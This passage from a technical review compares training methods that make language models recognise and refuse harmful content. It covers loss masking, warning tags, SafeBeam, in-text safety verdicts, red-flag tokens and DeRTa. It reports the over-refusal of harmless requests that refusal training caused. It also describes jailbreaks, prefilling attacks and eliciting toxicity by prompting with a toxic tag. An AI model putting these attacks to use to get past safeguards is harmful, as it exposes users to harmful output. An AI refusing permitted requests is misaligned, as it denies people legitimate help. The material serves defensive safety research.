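The researchers trained each new version three times, with different posts and a different data order each time. They measured toxic output by having the models continue 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and scoring the results with Perspective API. They measured recognition by training probes on the last layer's activations for comments from CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

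Both versions of SLUNG consistently recognised toxic comments better than the model trained with the ordinary loss, and they wrote much less toxic text. Wang and colleagues published these scores only as a chart, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps. The original OLMo 1B had the lowest toxicity score, so reading abusive text may have made the SLUNG models slightly more abusive, though far less so than learning to predict it.

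Surprisingly, a model recognised abuse better when it had not learned to write it. One possible explanation is that the researchers placed their probes on the last layer, which a model uses to choose the next word. A model that has learned to continue abusive posts must use that layer partly to work out which abusive word comes next, so the layer may hold less information about whether the comment is abusive. The researchers did not test this explanation.

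The ranking held after instruction tuning, which was supervised fine-tuning on 150,000 examples of requests and answers. Every model, including the original, got better at recognition, but no other version did better than SLUNG on one measure without doing worse on the other.

The most informative comparison is with the model trained only on harmless Reddit sentences, which recognised toxicity no better than the original. Extra practice with informal argument, which is common in both Reddit and CivilComments, was therefore not enough to improve the probes. Masked SLUNG also computed its loss only on ordinary training text and harmless Reddit sentences, but its context also included the toxic sentences around them. This was the main difference, so the improvement must have come from reading those sentences as context. A smaller difference is that deleting sentences leaves gaps in a post, which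 makes the rest harder to follow.

In a shorter experiment, the researchers trained each model once, on 1 billion tokens in total, and varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. As the amount grew, the models kept getting better at recognising toxic text under both masking and the ordinary loss, but their toxic output grew much more slowly under masking. Unlikelihood SLUNG offered a good compromise between recognition and toxic output only when there was little toxic text.

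### Labels, penalties and probes

SLUNG depends on the classifier that supplies the labels. The model learns to write any abusive sentence that the classifier misses. When the classifier flags a harmless sentence, masking only wastes some training text, but the unlikelihood loss teaches the model to avoid normal language. Wang and colleagues found that penalising the possibly toxic sentences slightly harmed the model, so in their unlikelihood version the model learned to predict all 81 million tokens in those sentences as usual. The two versions of SLUNG therefore differed in both labels and loss, so it is hard to tell which loss is better.

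Even when the penalty applied only to definitely toxic sentences, perplexity on harmless Reddit posts was 17.91, compared with 17.14 under masking. On OLMo's usual training text, all the new versions scored between 10.82 and 10.83. The penalty therefore worsened predictions only on the kind of writing in which the penalised sentences occurred. This is a drawback for a chatbot whose users write informally, and Wang and colleagues suggest masking for such cases.

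Labels can come from other sources. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the losses of two reference models, one trained on harmful content and one on the useful task, to decide which tokens to mask during fine-tuning. In *IF-GUIDE* (2025), Coalson, Bae and colleagues estimated how much each token in the training data would raise the probability of toxic completions. They selected the worst 2% of tokens, including the immediate neighbours of the most influential ones, and pretrained models from scratch, applying different losses to the selected tokens.

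An ordinary model with 410 million parameters wrote something toxic at least once in 25 tries for about 58% of the openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Removing documents that a toxicity classifier had flagged reduced this to 33%, and masking the selected tokens reduced it to 26%. The same classifier scored the output, which should have favoured removing documents, so masking's better result shows that choosing the right tokens matters. Penalising the tokens instead reduced the figure to 9%.

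Coalson and colleagues use a harsher penalty than the unlikelihood loss. They add log *p* to the loss, which pushes a token's score down with a strength of 1 − *p*. For "stupid" in the example, that is 0.8, and the push gets stronger as the word becomes less likely. The penalty term also has no lower limit, so the model can always reduce its loss further by making an improbable word even less probable. When they gave this term more weight than the ordinary loss, training broke down and the models repeated tokens endlessly. At equal weight, the damage was modest for the small model, but perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 17.8 to 23.0 for a model with a billion parameters.

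Probes do not measure refusal. Wang and colleagues did not test whether their models refused harmful requests, and they left tests of jailbreak resistance to future experiments with models pretrained from scratch. Orgad and colleagues found that refusal depended on a few neighbouring layers, while the ability to produce harmful answers was spread more widely through the network. A loss that improves how a model represents toxic text may leave those refusal layers unchanged.

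Wang and colleagues tested whether a model could use what it had read under a mask, though the text was harmless. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as high-risk, to stand in for copyrighted material. With the ordinary loss, the model answered 28.2% of questions about the authors fully correctly and used a name in 34.3% of its answers. With masking, it answered 20.8% fully correctly and used a name in only 4.1%, usually writing "he" or "she" instead. With the unlikelihood loss, it answered 22.3% fully correctly and used a name in 1.5%. Before fine-tuning, the model got only 3.5% right, so it had learned facts about people it rarely named under both masking and unlikelihood, although fewer than with the ordinary loss.

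### What a masked token still teaches

The same ability is a drawback when the harmful text contains dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford took the models from their medical experiment and fine-tuned them on medical text until each predicted it as well as an unfiltered model. The model trained with loss masking needed less than a quarter as much of this text as the one trained with removal. Rathi and Radford had expected that a model able to read the tokens might form useful representations of them. Wang and colleagues want a model to form such representations of toxic text, but a developer trying to keep a model ignorant of weapons would want to prevent them.

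Masking the loss on a token stops a model from being trained to predict it, but the model still uses the token as context for later predictions. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this context in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*. They replaced about a tenth of the training tokens with wrong words that fitted the preceding text, then measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. Masking the loss on exactly those words did not improve the results, because later predictions still relied on them.

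They then restored the loss and added a learned signal to the model's input that marked each wrong word as unreliable. This undid about 40% of the damage. Wrong words differ from abuse, because people who reply to an insult are reacting to something that was really there. But the result suggests that if harmful text teaches a model something bad as context, such as how to reply approvingly to an insult, masking the loss on that text will not prevent it.

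Developers can also put a special warning token into the training text and mask the loss on that token, so that the model learns to respond to the warning but not to write it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested this method in the midtraining of a model with 120 billion parameters. After further fine-tuning on risky advice, the model was markedly safer and slightly more capable than one trained identically except for the mask. The researchers do not know why the mask made such a difference.

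## Warning tags and safety judgements inserted into the training text

Developers can also label harmful text without changing the training loss. The model still learns to predict the harmful passage, but a tag or short safety judgement beside it marks it as harmful. If the model learns to associate the label with harmful content, developers can later use the label to steer or stop the model's output.

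### Tags before the text

Gehman and colleagues had little success with tags on GPT-2. After GPT-2 was finished, they trained it briefly on a random sample of about 150,000 documents, each with a single tag at the top. Such a tag gives little information about which sentences in a long web page are abusive.

Korbak and colleagues tagged every sentence from the start of pretraining, a method they call conditional training. They scored each sentence with a toxicity classifier called Detoxify and put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it, depending on whether its score passed a threshold. The model learned to predict both tags and sentences with the ordinary pretraining loss. To generate text, they gave the model the "good" tag and let it continue.

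An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose that 10% of the sentences beginning "He called her" have the bad tag, and that the next word is "stupid" in 60% of those and in 1% of the others. A model trained without tags learns to write "stupid" with a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 7%. A model trained with tags learns to write it with a probability of 1% after the good tag and 60% after the bad tag.

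When the models wrote freely, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 for an ordinary model and 0.0011 for the one trained with tags. Detoxify supplied both the tags and the scores, so the comparison favours the method. Tagging also reduced toxicity more than filtering did. The tagged model was slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, whereas filtering made the model worse at this. Tagging sentences worked much better than tagging whole documents. Tagging only the second half of the training data was less effective, and tagging only the last tenth was worse still.

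The tagged model remained vulnerable to prompts written to elicit toxic answers. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for such prompts over ten rounds, and the toxicity of the answers was still rising at the end.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, wrote their labels in ordinary words. They split their training data into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective API. About 4% of the samples scored 0.5 or more, and about 35% scored below 0.1. One method, MEDA, put "toxicity: 0.5" or "toxicity: 0.1" in front of samples in these two groups. The other, INST, used a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." They left some samples in both groups unlabelled so that the models would also learn from text without labels.

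They tested four models with 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters on RealToxicityPrompts, putting the non-toxic label before each prompt. Compared with ordinary training, INST reduced the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic completion by 61%, MEDA by 54%, and replacing the toxic samples with clean ones by only 17%. But INST's advantage almost disappeared when they left out the label, so the training had hardly changed what the models wrote by default.

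Simple labels also worked better than precise ones. When the researchers gave the smallest model exact scores such as 0.67 instead of MEDA's two values, the reduction shrank from 36% to 7%.

The same models took four tests of recognition, such as judging whether a post was offensive, with 32 labelled examples in the prompt. The results are some evidence against the idea that a model must read toxic text to recognise it. INST improved the average score by 1.3%, but replacing the toxic samples improved it by 2.5%. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, INST did better, with an improvement of 12.7% compared with 11.5% for replacement.

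Removing toxic documents without replacing them, on the other hand, lowered recognition by 8% in a small model. One filter worked on samples and the other on whole documents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing the removed text. Still, having less text may explain part of the loss in recognition that Longpre and colleagues found.

Tags can also make a model more harmful. Prabhumoye and colleagues point out that anyone can get toxic text from the model by putting the toxic label in a prompt.

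*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) deliberately applies this two-way control to dangerous knowledge. The method marks hazardous sentences with a special token during continued pretraining. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer hazardous questions only when the token is present and refuse them otherwise. Without the token, accuracy on hazardous questions fell by over 75%, while the model kept about 90% of its competence in neighbouring subjects.

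The knowledge is still in the model, so this method suits a company that controls what reaches its model. It does not protect a model whose weights anyone can download, and *Mark, Don't Erase* excludes attackers who have the weights from its claims. The marking is also crude, because it depends on how closely a sentence's wording resembles lists of keywords.

### How SafeLM's training data was made

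Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined tags with several kinds of rewritten text to make SafeLM, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

The researchers began by scoring web pages for harm from 0 to 5. An OpenAI model scored 10,000 pages, and the researchers trained a small classifier on the results. A second language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, also scored the pages. The researchers gave each page the higher of the two scores because they preferred false alarms to missed harm. Llama 3.1 8B, which they tried and rejected, badly misjudged an article about robotic sunglasses, giving it a 4 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

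Next, a language model rewrote the pages with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm in context. For example, a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Other pages became podcasts or classroom lessons. The rewriting produced more than 100 billion tokens.

For pages with scores of 4 and 5, the researchers instead used a model to turn each page into a dialogue in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses, gives a reason and sometimes offers an alternative. The model then turned these dialogues into articles about why the behaviour was wrong, which the researchers call moral education.

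Finally, Maini and colleagues added a warning tag, a special token that they inserted only in passages the scoring had marked as unsafe. They placed it at random positions, and the number of tags was at most 5% of the passage's length.

A model that learned this pattern perfectly would give the tag a probability of 5% throughout a passage it knew to be unsafe, and 0% in one it knew to be safe. When it was unsure, the probability would lie in between:

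$$P(\text{tag next} \mid \text{text so far}) \approx 0.05 \times P(\text{unsafe passage} \mid \text{text so far})$$

The tag's probability is therefore a running estimate of how likely the passage is to be harmful. However, safe text contains no tags, so the first tag shows that the passage is harmful. It comes after about 20 tokens on average, and from then on the model can predict more tags without judging the text. This may partly explain why a higher rate of tags didn't help. Maini and colleagues tried 3%, 5% and 10%, and the attack success rate (ASR) was lowest at 5%.

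### Avoiding the tag with SafeBeam

Scattering warning tags through the training text doesn't teach a model to stop, because the unsafe passages continue after each tag and the model learns to continue too. Maini and colleagues therefore changed how the model chooses its words, using a procedure they call SafeBeam.

SafeBeam is a version of beam search. At each step, beam search extends several possible continuations with likely next tokens and keeps the most probable of these candidates. SafeBeam first discards the half of the candidates most likely to be followed by the warning tag, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

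The table shows one step with invented numbers. The text so far is "Your singing is", and the search keeps two continuations.

| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability of the tag afterwards | Beam search | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.40 | 0.040 | keeps | discards |
| lovely | 0.25 | 0.001 | keeps | keeps |
| loud | 0.20 | 0.012 | discards | discards |
| better | 0.10 | 0.002 | discards | keeps |

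SafeBeam always discards half the candidates, so it has no fixed standard of harm. If all of them are harmful, it keeps the mildest half, and if none are, it discards half over trivial differences. Sam and colleagues, who reused SafeLM's data, also ended the answer whenever the model itself produced the tag, so that a standard refusal could replace the answer.

They found that SafeBeam worked best when the tags and rewritten text were present from the start of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, a later start had often been better. A developer therefore needs to know how the model will generate text before deciding when to introduce the tags.

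### What SafeLM's results say about exposure

After safety tuning, all versions of SafeLM refused nearly every direct harmful request, so Maini and colleagues needed a harder test to tell them apart. They fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning tends to make a model refuse less often. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

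| Pretraining data | ASR after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | about 8% |

The versions without tags averaged between 42.7% and 43.5% on nine tests of general ability, so none of these changes to the data lowered the scores much.

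The first two rows are the most direct test of exposure to harmful text. The model that had read unfiltered pages complied five percentage points less often than the one that had read only the safest pages. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found using 4chan posts, although most of SafeLM's web text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection chosen for its educational value, which contains little of the abuse found on 4chan.

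The next three rows provide less evidence about exposure, because the added text is itself safe. The rewritten pages covered lynching without exposing the model to racist text. The refusal dialogues and moral lessons also trained the model to refuse, which is the same problem as in Sam and colleagues' experiment. No version combined them with the original harmful pages.

The effect of the tags is also hard to isolate. Maini and colleagues concluded that tags need to be present in pretraining because the ASR was about 8% for a model with tags in pretraining and about 30% for one with tags only in fine-tuning. But the 30% model had ordinary pretraining, while the 8% model was apparently also pretrained on the rewritten text, refusals and lessons. It is fairer to compare each model with a similar one without tags. In those comparisons, tags in pretraining lowered the ASR from 20% to about 8%,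 and tags in fine-tuning lowered it from 38.8% to about 30%. Pretraining still looks better, but by much less than the gap between 8% and 30% suggests.

Some of the drop to 8% may also be due to SafeBeam rather than to what the model learned about harm. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that SafeLM's tags are much less effective without SafeBeam.

### A verdict after each segment

*Beyond Safe Data* also objects to the random placement of SafeLM's tags, because a tag can come before the unsafe words it is supposed to mark. Its own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, puts a judgement after the text.

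The researchers split each pretraining document into segments of whole sentences, up to 100 words long. A small safety classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, classified each segment, and they added its verdict to the end. The verdict was either "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as "Violent". After an unsafe verdict, they also added the token that marks the end of a document, so that the model would learn to stop there.

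They did the same with the answers used in supervised fine-tuning, and also added a verdict on the user's request at the start of each answer. This trained the model to judge the request, write a little and then judge what it had written.

The position of a label determines what the model practises:

| Position | What the model practises | How developers can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the text | Writing text that fits the label | Start the model off with the "good" label |
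| At random in the text | Estimating, word by word, whether the passage is unsafe | Discard continuations that make the tag likely |
| After the text | Judging text it has just read | Let the model judge its own answer and stop |

A model also learns to predict a label placed before the text, but it can only guess what will follow. A verdict at the end requires it to use the whole segment, but the model may have written up to 100 words of a harmful answer by then. Shorter segments reduce this problem, and they also made small models more resistant to attacks.

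To test how well models recognise unsafe content, the researchers pretrained two models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. One was trained on safety verdicts in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and the other only in fine-tuning. Both then judged whether answers to requests from four safety benchmarks, including HarmBench and XSTest, were safe. Recall is the share of unsafe answers that a model identified, and precision is the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that were correct.

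| Verdicts in | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 80.4% | 97.8% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 91.2% | 94.9% |

For every 1,000 unsafe answers, the model with verdicts in pretraining caught about 912 instead of 804, but it also wrongly flagged about 49 safe answers instead of 18. This trade-off is good if someone reviews the flagged answers, but less attractive if each false alarm blocks a harmless reply.

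Both models read the same web pages, so the comparison shows the benefit of the verdicts and not of exposure to harmful text.

The classifier that produced the verdicts had a recall of 91.3% on answers from the same benchmarks. The model trained on those verdicts had almost exactly the same recall, and could hardly have done much better. The classifier was less reliable on requests, where it judged over a third of the safe ones to be unsafe, so a model trained on its verdicts may also tend to treat safe requests as unsafe.

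Verdicts in pretraining kept their advantage in models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But the models with verdicts only in fine-tuning improved quickly with size, so the gap may be small in the much larger models that people use. The researchers suggest that large models might need verdicts only in the later part of pretraining, which would also avoid the need to judge every page.

Safety judgements in the pretraining text gave almost no protection against attacks unless the fine-tuning data contained them too. A model can learn to judge text and then stop doing so when it answers.

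### MedSafetyWorld

*Beyond Safe Data* also tests whether a model can learn to give harmful answers from safe text alone. The researchers couldn't test this with web text because nobody knows everything it contains, so they invented a small world, MedSafetyWorld, with 10,000 imaginary drugs and 1,500 health outcomes. They used templates to write sentences about which drug causes which outcome.

Some outcomes are safe, such as lower blood pressure, and others are dangerous, such as heart failure. Forward sentences go from a drug to its outcome, and reverse sentences go from an outcome to a drug that causes it. Only reverse sentences about dangerous outcomes count as harmful, because a poisoner could use them to find a drug. The forward sentence "Drug B leads to heart failure" counts as safe, since a patient may need to know about side effects.

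The researchers pretrained models with 135 million parameters under five conditions:

1. The baseline kept all the sentences.
2. Filtering removed the harmful ones.
3. Filtering-plus removed every sentence that mentioned a dangerous outcome.
4. Rewriting kept the harmful sentences but reworded them to describe the outcome as dangerous.
5. The verdict condition used the filtered data and added safety verdicts.

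The researchers then fine-tuned every model to answer safe questions and refuse harmful ones. All the models refused harmful questions when asked directly. The researchers next tried a prefilling attack, and separately fine-tuned the models further on harmless examples to see whether they would still refuse. They gave the baseline's attack results only in a chart.

| Condition | ASR, prefilling attack | ASR after harmless fine-tuning |
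|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Filtering-plus | close to 0% | close to 0% |
| Rewriting | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Verdicts | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Filtering failed because the model could infer the harmful answers. Its training text still stated that drug B leads to heart failure, and it gave many safe facts in both directions, so the model could reverse the dangerous fact too. Filtering-plus prevented this by removing the fact itself, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Accuracy on the same questions was 75.0% with verdicts.

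Rewriting did worse than filtering, presumably because the reworded sentences still connected the drug with the outcome. SafeLM's rewriting also keeps the facts on a page. This does little damage when the problem is the page's attitude, as with a racist joke, but information about a poison is just as useful to a poisoner when it comes with a warning.

The verdict model and the filtered model read the same sentences in pretraining, none of them harmful, but only the verdict model read them with verdicts. It resisted both tests far better than the filtered model. In this world, at least, a model could learn to withhold harmful answers without reading examples of them.

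Training on safety verdicts during pretraining also made the model more resistant to one form of the prefilling attack, in which the answer began with a forged "Safe" verdict. The attack worked 7.6% of the time on this model, compared with 44.2% on a model trained on verdicts only in fine-tuning.

MedSafetyWorld tests dangerous knowledge, where harm consists of stating a particular fact, so its results do not conflict with the findings on toxic text.

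### Red flags in a model's own answers

Researchers can also add labels much later in training, when the model already answers requests and refuses some of them. In *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Special Red Flag Tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to produce a special "red flag" token as soon as their own answer turned harmful.

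They needed harmful answers for this, so they disabled the refusals of a model and collected 32 answers to each harmful request in HarmBench's training set. For each answer they picked a random position *i*, usually near the beginning, and inserted the flag there. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = 3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flag}} + D_{\text{after}} + 8\,D_{\text{harmless}}$$

The first part trains the model to produce the flag:

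$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flag}} = -\sum_{j=k}^{i} \log P_\theta(\text{flag} \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here *x* is the harmful request, *y<sub>&lt;j</sub>* is the part of the harmful answer before position *j*, and *k* is the first position where the flag may appear. The sum covers every position from *k* to *i*, so the model learns that the flag would be correct at any of them.

The other two parts measure how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and both are zero if nothing has changed. *D*<sub>after</sub> covers the part of the harmful answer that follows the flag, and *D*<sub>harmless</sub> covers answers to 5,000 ordinary requests. They keep the model's writing as it was, apart from the flag.

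The model sees the harmful answer as context but isn't trained to predict it, as in masked SLUNG. With the pretraining tags, the model still trains on harmful text with the ordinary loss.

The company running the model can use the flag even when it doesn't appear in the output, by reading its probability at each step and treating the answer as harmful once that probability passes a threshold. Xhonneux and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1% for two of the models and 1% for the third. It has to be this low because the rest of the training keeps the model close to its original behaviour, in which it never produced the flag.

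The researchers compared the movable flag with one that could appear only as the first token of an answer. The movable flag did slightly better against every attack, with the largest lead against the automated attack published with AdvBench. Unlike a first-token flag, which can depend only on the request, it can respond to what the model has started to write. It detected nearly all harmful answers in prefilling attacks and when the researchers asked the same question up to 16 times to try to get one harmful answer.

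The flag also worked in conversations of about 2,000 tokens, although the models were trained only on single exchanges. General test scores stayed close to those of the original models. The defence was weakest against the automated attack, which needs access to the model's parameters. The flag helped there, but many attacks still succeeded.

These tests counted an attack as a failure if the model refused, or if the flag's probability passed the threshold even though the model wrote the harmful answer in full. The results therefore measure recognition more than refusal. Flagged answers are still harmful, so the method protects people only if the company blocks those answers before anyone can read them.

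## Refusals trained after the start of a harmful answer

Developers can train a model to stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse, using examples in which a refusal follows the start of such an answer. This differs from a red flag token, which marks an answer that has turned harmful while the model keeps writing it.

### Refusing at once or not at all

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* found that two Llama 3 models, which Meta had already safety-tuned, almost never began a refusal after the first few words of an answer. The test used 800 harmful queries from six kinds of attack. The 70-billion-parameter model produced a refusal word such as "sorry" within its first five tokens in 441 answers, and later than that in only 2. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the counts were 478 and 2.

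This refusal position bias causes two problems. The model has to decide whether to refuse before it has written anything, when a disguised request may still look harmless. It also was not trained to stop in the middle of an answer if the harm becomes clear later. For example, one of the six attacks hides the request in a programming task, and the harm becomes clear only after the model has completed part of the code.

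Qi and colleagues tested the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety tuning, on 330 harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining had already taught the model how text continues after an apology, so safety tuning only needs to make the apology likely for the model to pass an ordinary safety test. That seems to be most of what safety tuning does. When the researchers compared safety-tuned models with their base versions on harmful answers, the predictions differed much more for the first few tokens than for later ones.

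Simple arithmetic shows why that is fragile. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model starts one, multiplied by the probability that it then continues it. If these are 0.001 and 0.9, the probability of a harmful answer is 0.0009, and the model looks very safe. In a prefilling attack, however, the tester supplies the start of the answer, so the probability rises to 0.9.

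Neither of the usual training methods corrects a model's tendency to continue a harmful answer once it has started one. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning do not start explaining a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on answers that the model itself has written. Once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, the model is hardly ever penalised for continuing after a harmful start.

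### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues added the missing cases by hand. They collected 256 sets, each containing a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. They cut the harmful answer after *k* tokens and trained the model to continue with the refusal. For the message about the classmate's singing, the result might be "People only clap I won't write something meant to hurt her." Both people and models would be unlikely to write this unprompted.

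The loss they minimised is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

where 𝔼 denotes an average over the training examples. The first part is the loss on the refusal, given the request and the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time *k* is 0, which makes an ordinary safety example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second part keeps the model's other behaviour stable by training it on ordinary requests *x′* with the answers *y′* that it gave before this training. The weight *α* was 0.2.

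Training on this small amount of data lowered the attack success rate (ASR) against Llama 2 7B Chat from 42.1% to 2.8% when five tokens of a harmful answer were already written, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when 40 were. The automated attack published with AdvBench, which does not write any of the answer, succeeded 19.0% of the time, down from 65.6%. General helpfulness fell slightly.

These prefilling tests stayed well within the 100 tokens that the training covered. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tried much longer prefixes on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained in the same way. After 500 harmful tokens, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The original Gemma refused at most 1.3% of the time, so the training partly carried over to depths it had not covered. The problem also affected Anthropic's proprietary Claude Sonnet 4,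 released in 2025, which refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 harmful tokens.

### Decoupled Refusal Training

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* proposes a method called Decoupled Refusal Training, or DeRTa, which uses harmful prefixes and adds a second kind of practice. With *q* for the request, *r* for the safe answer and *r̂* for the harmful one, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(r \mid q, \hat r_{<k})\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat r|} \log P_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid q, \hat r_{<t})\Big]$$

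The first term is the loss on the safe answer after a harmful prefix, as in the recovery examples, except that the prefix can end anywhere in the harmful answer. The second term, which the researchers call Reinforced Transition Optimization (RTO), trains the model to predict "sorry" as the next token at every position in the harmful answer.

An example shows how much more practice RTO gives. The harmful answer is "People only clap because you've stopped", with each word counted as one token, and the safe answer begins with "Sorry". Suppose the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.40 right after the request and 0.01 once the harmful answer has begun, and the random cut falls after two words. The table gives the loss on "Sorry" at each position.

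| Harmful words so far | Next harmful word | Harmful prefix | RTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | People | – | 0.92 |
| People | only | – | 4.61 |
| People only | clap | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| People only clap | because | – | 4.61 |
| People only clap because | you've | – | 4.61 |
| People only clap because you've | stopped | – | 4.61 |

The harmful prefix trains the model to switch to a refusal at one point in the answer, while RTO trains it to switch at six. The difference is much larger for longer answers. If 3,000 harmful answers had 200 tokens each, one pass through them would contain 3,000 switches with harmful prefixes and 600,000 with RTO. The advantage of the harmful prefix is that the model also learns to write the rest of the refusal, whereas RTO trains only the one word.

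The harmful words appear in both terms only as context, so they have no loss of their own. If the loss also counted them, the model would learn to start an insult with "People only" after such a request, then apologise and refuse.

RTO nevertheless makes the harmful words less likely. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so raising the probability of "sorry" lowers the rest. The gradient lowers every other token's score with a strength equal to that token's probability. If the model gives "clap" a probability of 0.6 after "People only", the gradient lowers the score of "clap" with a strength of 0.6. Unlike the unlikelihood loss in SLUNG, RTO also determines which word replaces the harmful one, because the lost probability goes to "sorry".

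### Results on six attacks

The researchers trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and two Mistral models. They mostly used base versions, so that earlier safety tuning would not affect the results. The training data consisted of 60,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers and 3,000 harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers. The harmful ones came from a Llama 3 model that the researchers had trained to give harmful answers.

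The researchers tested the models on 200 harmful questions, half of them from HarmBench, and judged the answers by hand. They used only 50 questions each for PAIR and AutoDAN because these attacks need so much computation. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama 3 70B, in per cent. The DPO column comes from a comparison that used the same safe answers as the preferred ones and the same harmful answers as the rejected ones.

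| Attack | Standard safety tuning | DPO | Harmful prefix | RTO | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack (request hidden in code) | 86.0 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| PAIR (another model rewords the request) | 76.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 | 36.0 | 24.0 |
| JailbreakChat (handwritten jailbreak) | 41.0 | 39.5 | 35.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| SelfCipher (pretended secret code) | 51.5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
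| CompletingAttack (no chat formatting) | 95.0 | 85.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| AutoDAN (automated search for jailbreaks) | 74.0 | 64.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 70.6 | 60.9 | 47.3 | 14.6 | 8.8 |

With both terms, the average fell from 70.6% to 8.8%. DeRTa also reduced the average from 34.9% to 2.2% for the 70B Instruct version, which Meta had already safety-tuned. For the larger Mistral model, the individual results in the paper's table average 77.1% before and 12.6% after, but the paper's text gives 79.1% and 8.7%. Helpfulness scores barely changed, though the models refused many more harmless requests until the researchers added borderline examples to the training data.

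RTO accounts for most of the improvement. The first four attacks in the table are "black-box" attacks, which only require sending the model a prompt. The harmful prefix alone lowered their average success rate only from 63.6% to 55.8%, and nearly all of that drop came from SelfCipher. RTO alone lowered the average to 17.6%, and both terms together lowered it to 11.8%. The added benefit of combining them is less certain, because the largest differences are on PAIR and AutoDAN, where a single question changes the result by two percentage points.

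Harmful prefixes worked well against CompletingAttack, which resembles the training examples most closely. It removes the formatting that separates the user's request from the model's answer, so the model treats the request as text to continue. Harmful prefixes made no difference against CodeAttack, which looks nothing like the training data. Qi and colleagues had made their model much more resistant with nearly the same method, but mostly against attacks that target the opening words of an answer.

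DPO also learns from harmful answers, but with the same 3,000 pairs it lowered the average only to 60.9%. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* therefore concludes that including harmful answers in the training data is not enough to explain RTO's success. DPO probably did less well because it scores each answer as a whole. It can make a harmful answer much less probable than a safe one by lowering the probability of the opening words alone, which leaves the model able to continue a harmful answer once it has begun.

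DPO can be made less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) arranged the preference pairs in a planned order. Averaged over three models, this suppressed the tokens between the 20th and 100th of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. The models also resisted prefilling attacks better.

### Refusing later in the answer

DeRTa moved refusals later in the answers, as its designers intended. With standard safety tuning, 20% of refusal words came after the start of a safe answer. Training with harmful prefixes, RTO or both raised this share to between 50% and 55%. In 22.3% of answers from models trained with RTO, a refusal word came after the 30th token.

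A refusal does not help if the model has already given the dangerous instructions, so the researchers scored the answers again under a stricter rule, which counted an answer as harmful if it contained even one harmful step before the apology. The results hardly changed, because the models had usually written something like "Certainly!" and then apologised before giving any harmful steps.

These results don't settle whether the models became better at recognising harm. A model could produce the same results by refusing more readily whenever a text looks at all suspicious, and the extra refusals of harmless requests suggest that this happened to some extent. The researchers did not train probes or ask the models to classify texts, either of which would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

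### Why refusal training concentrates at the start

Training on refusals mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer, even though the standard loss counts every token in the refusal. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain this by what they call autoregressive consistency, which means that a language model tends to keep to the direction its answer has already taken.

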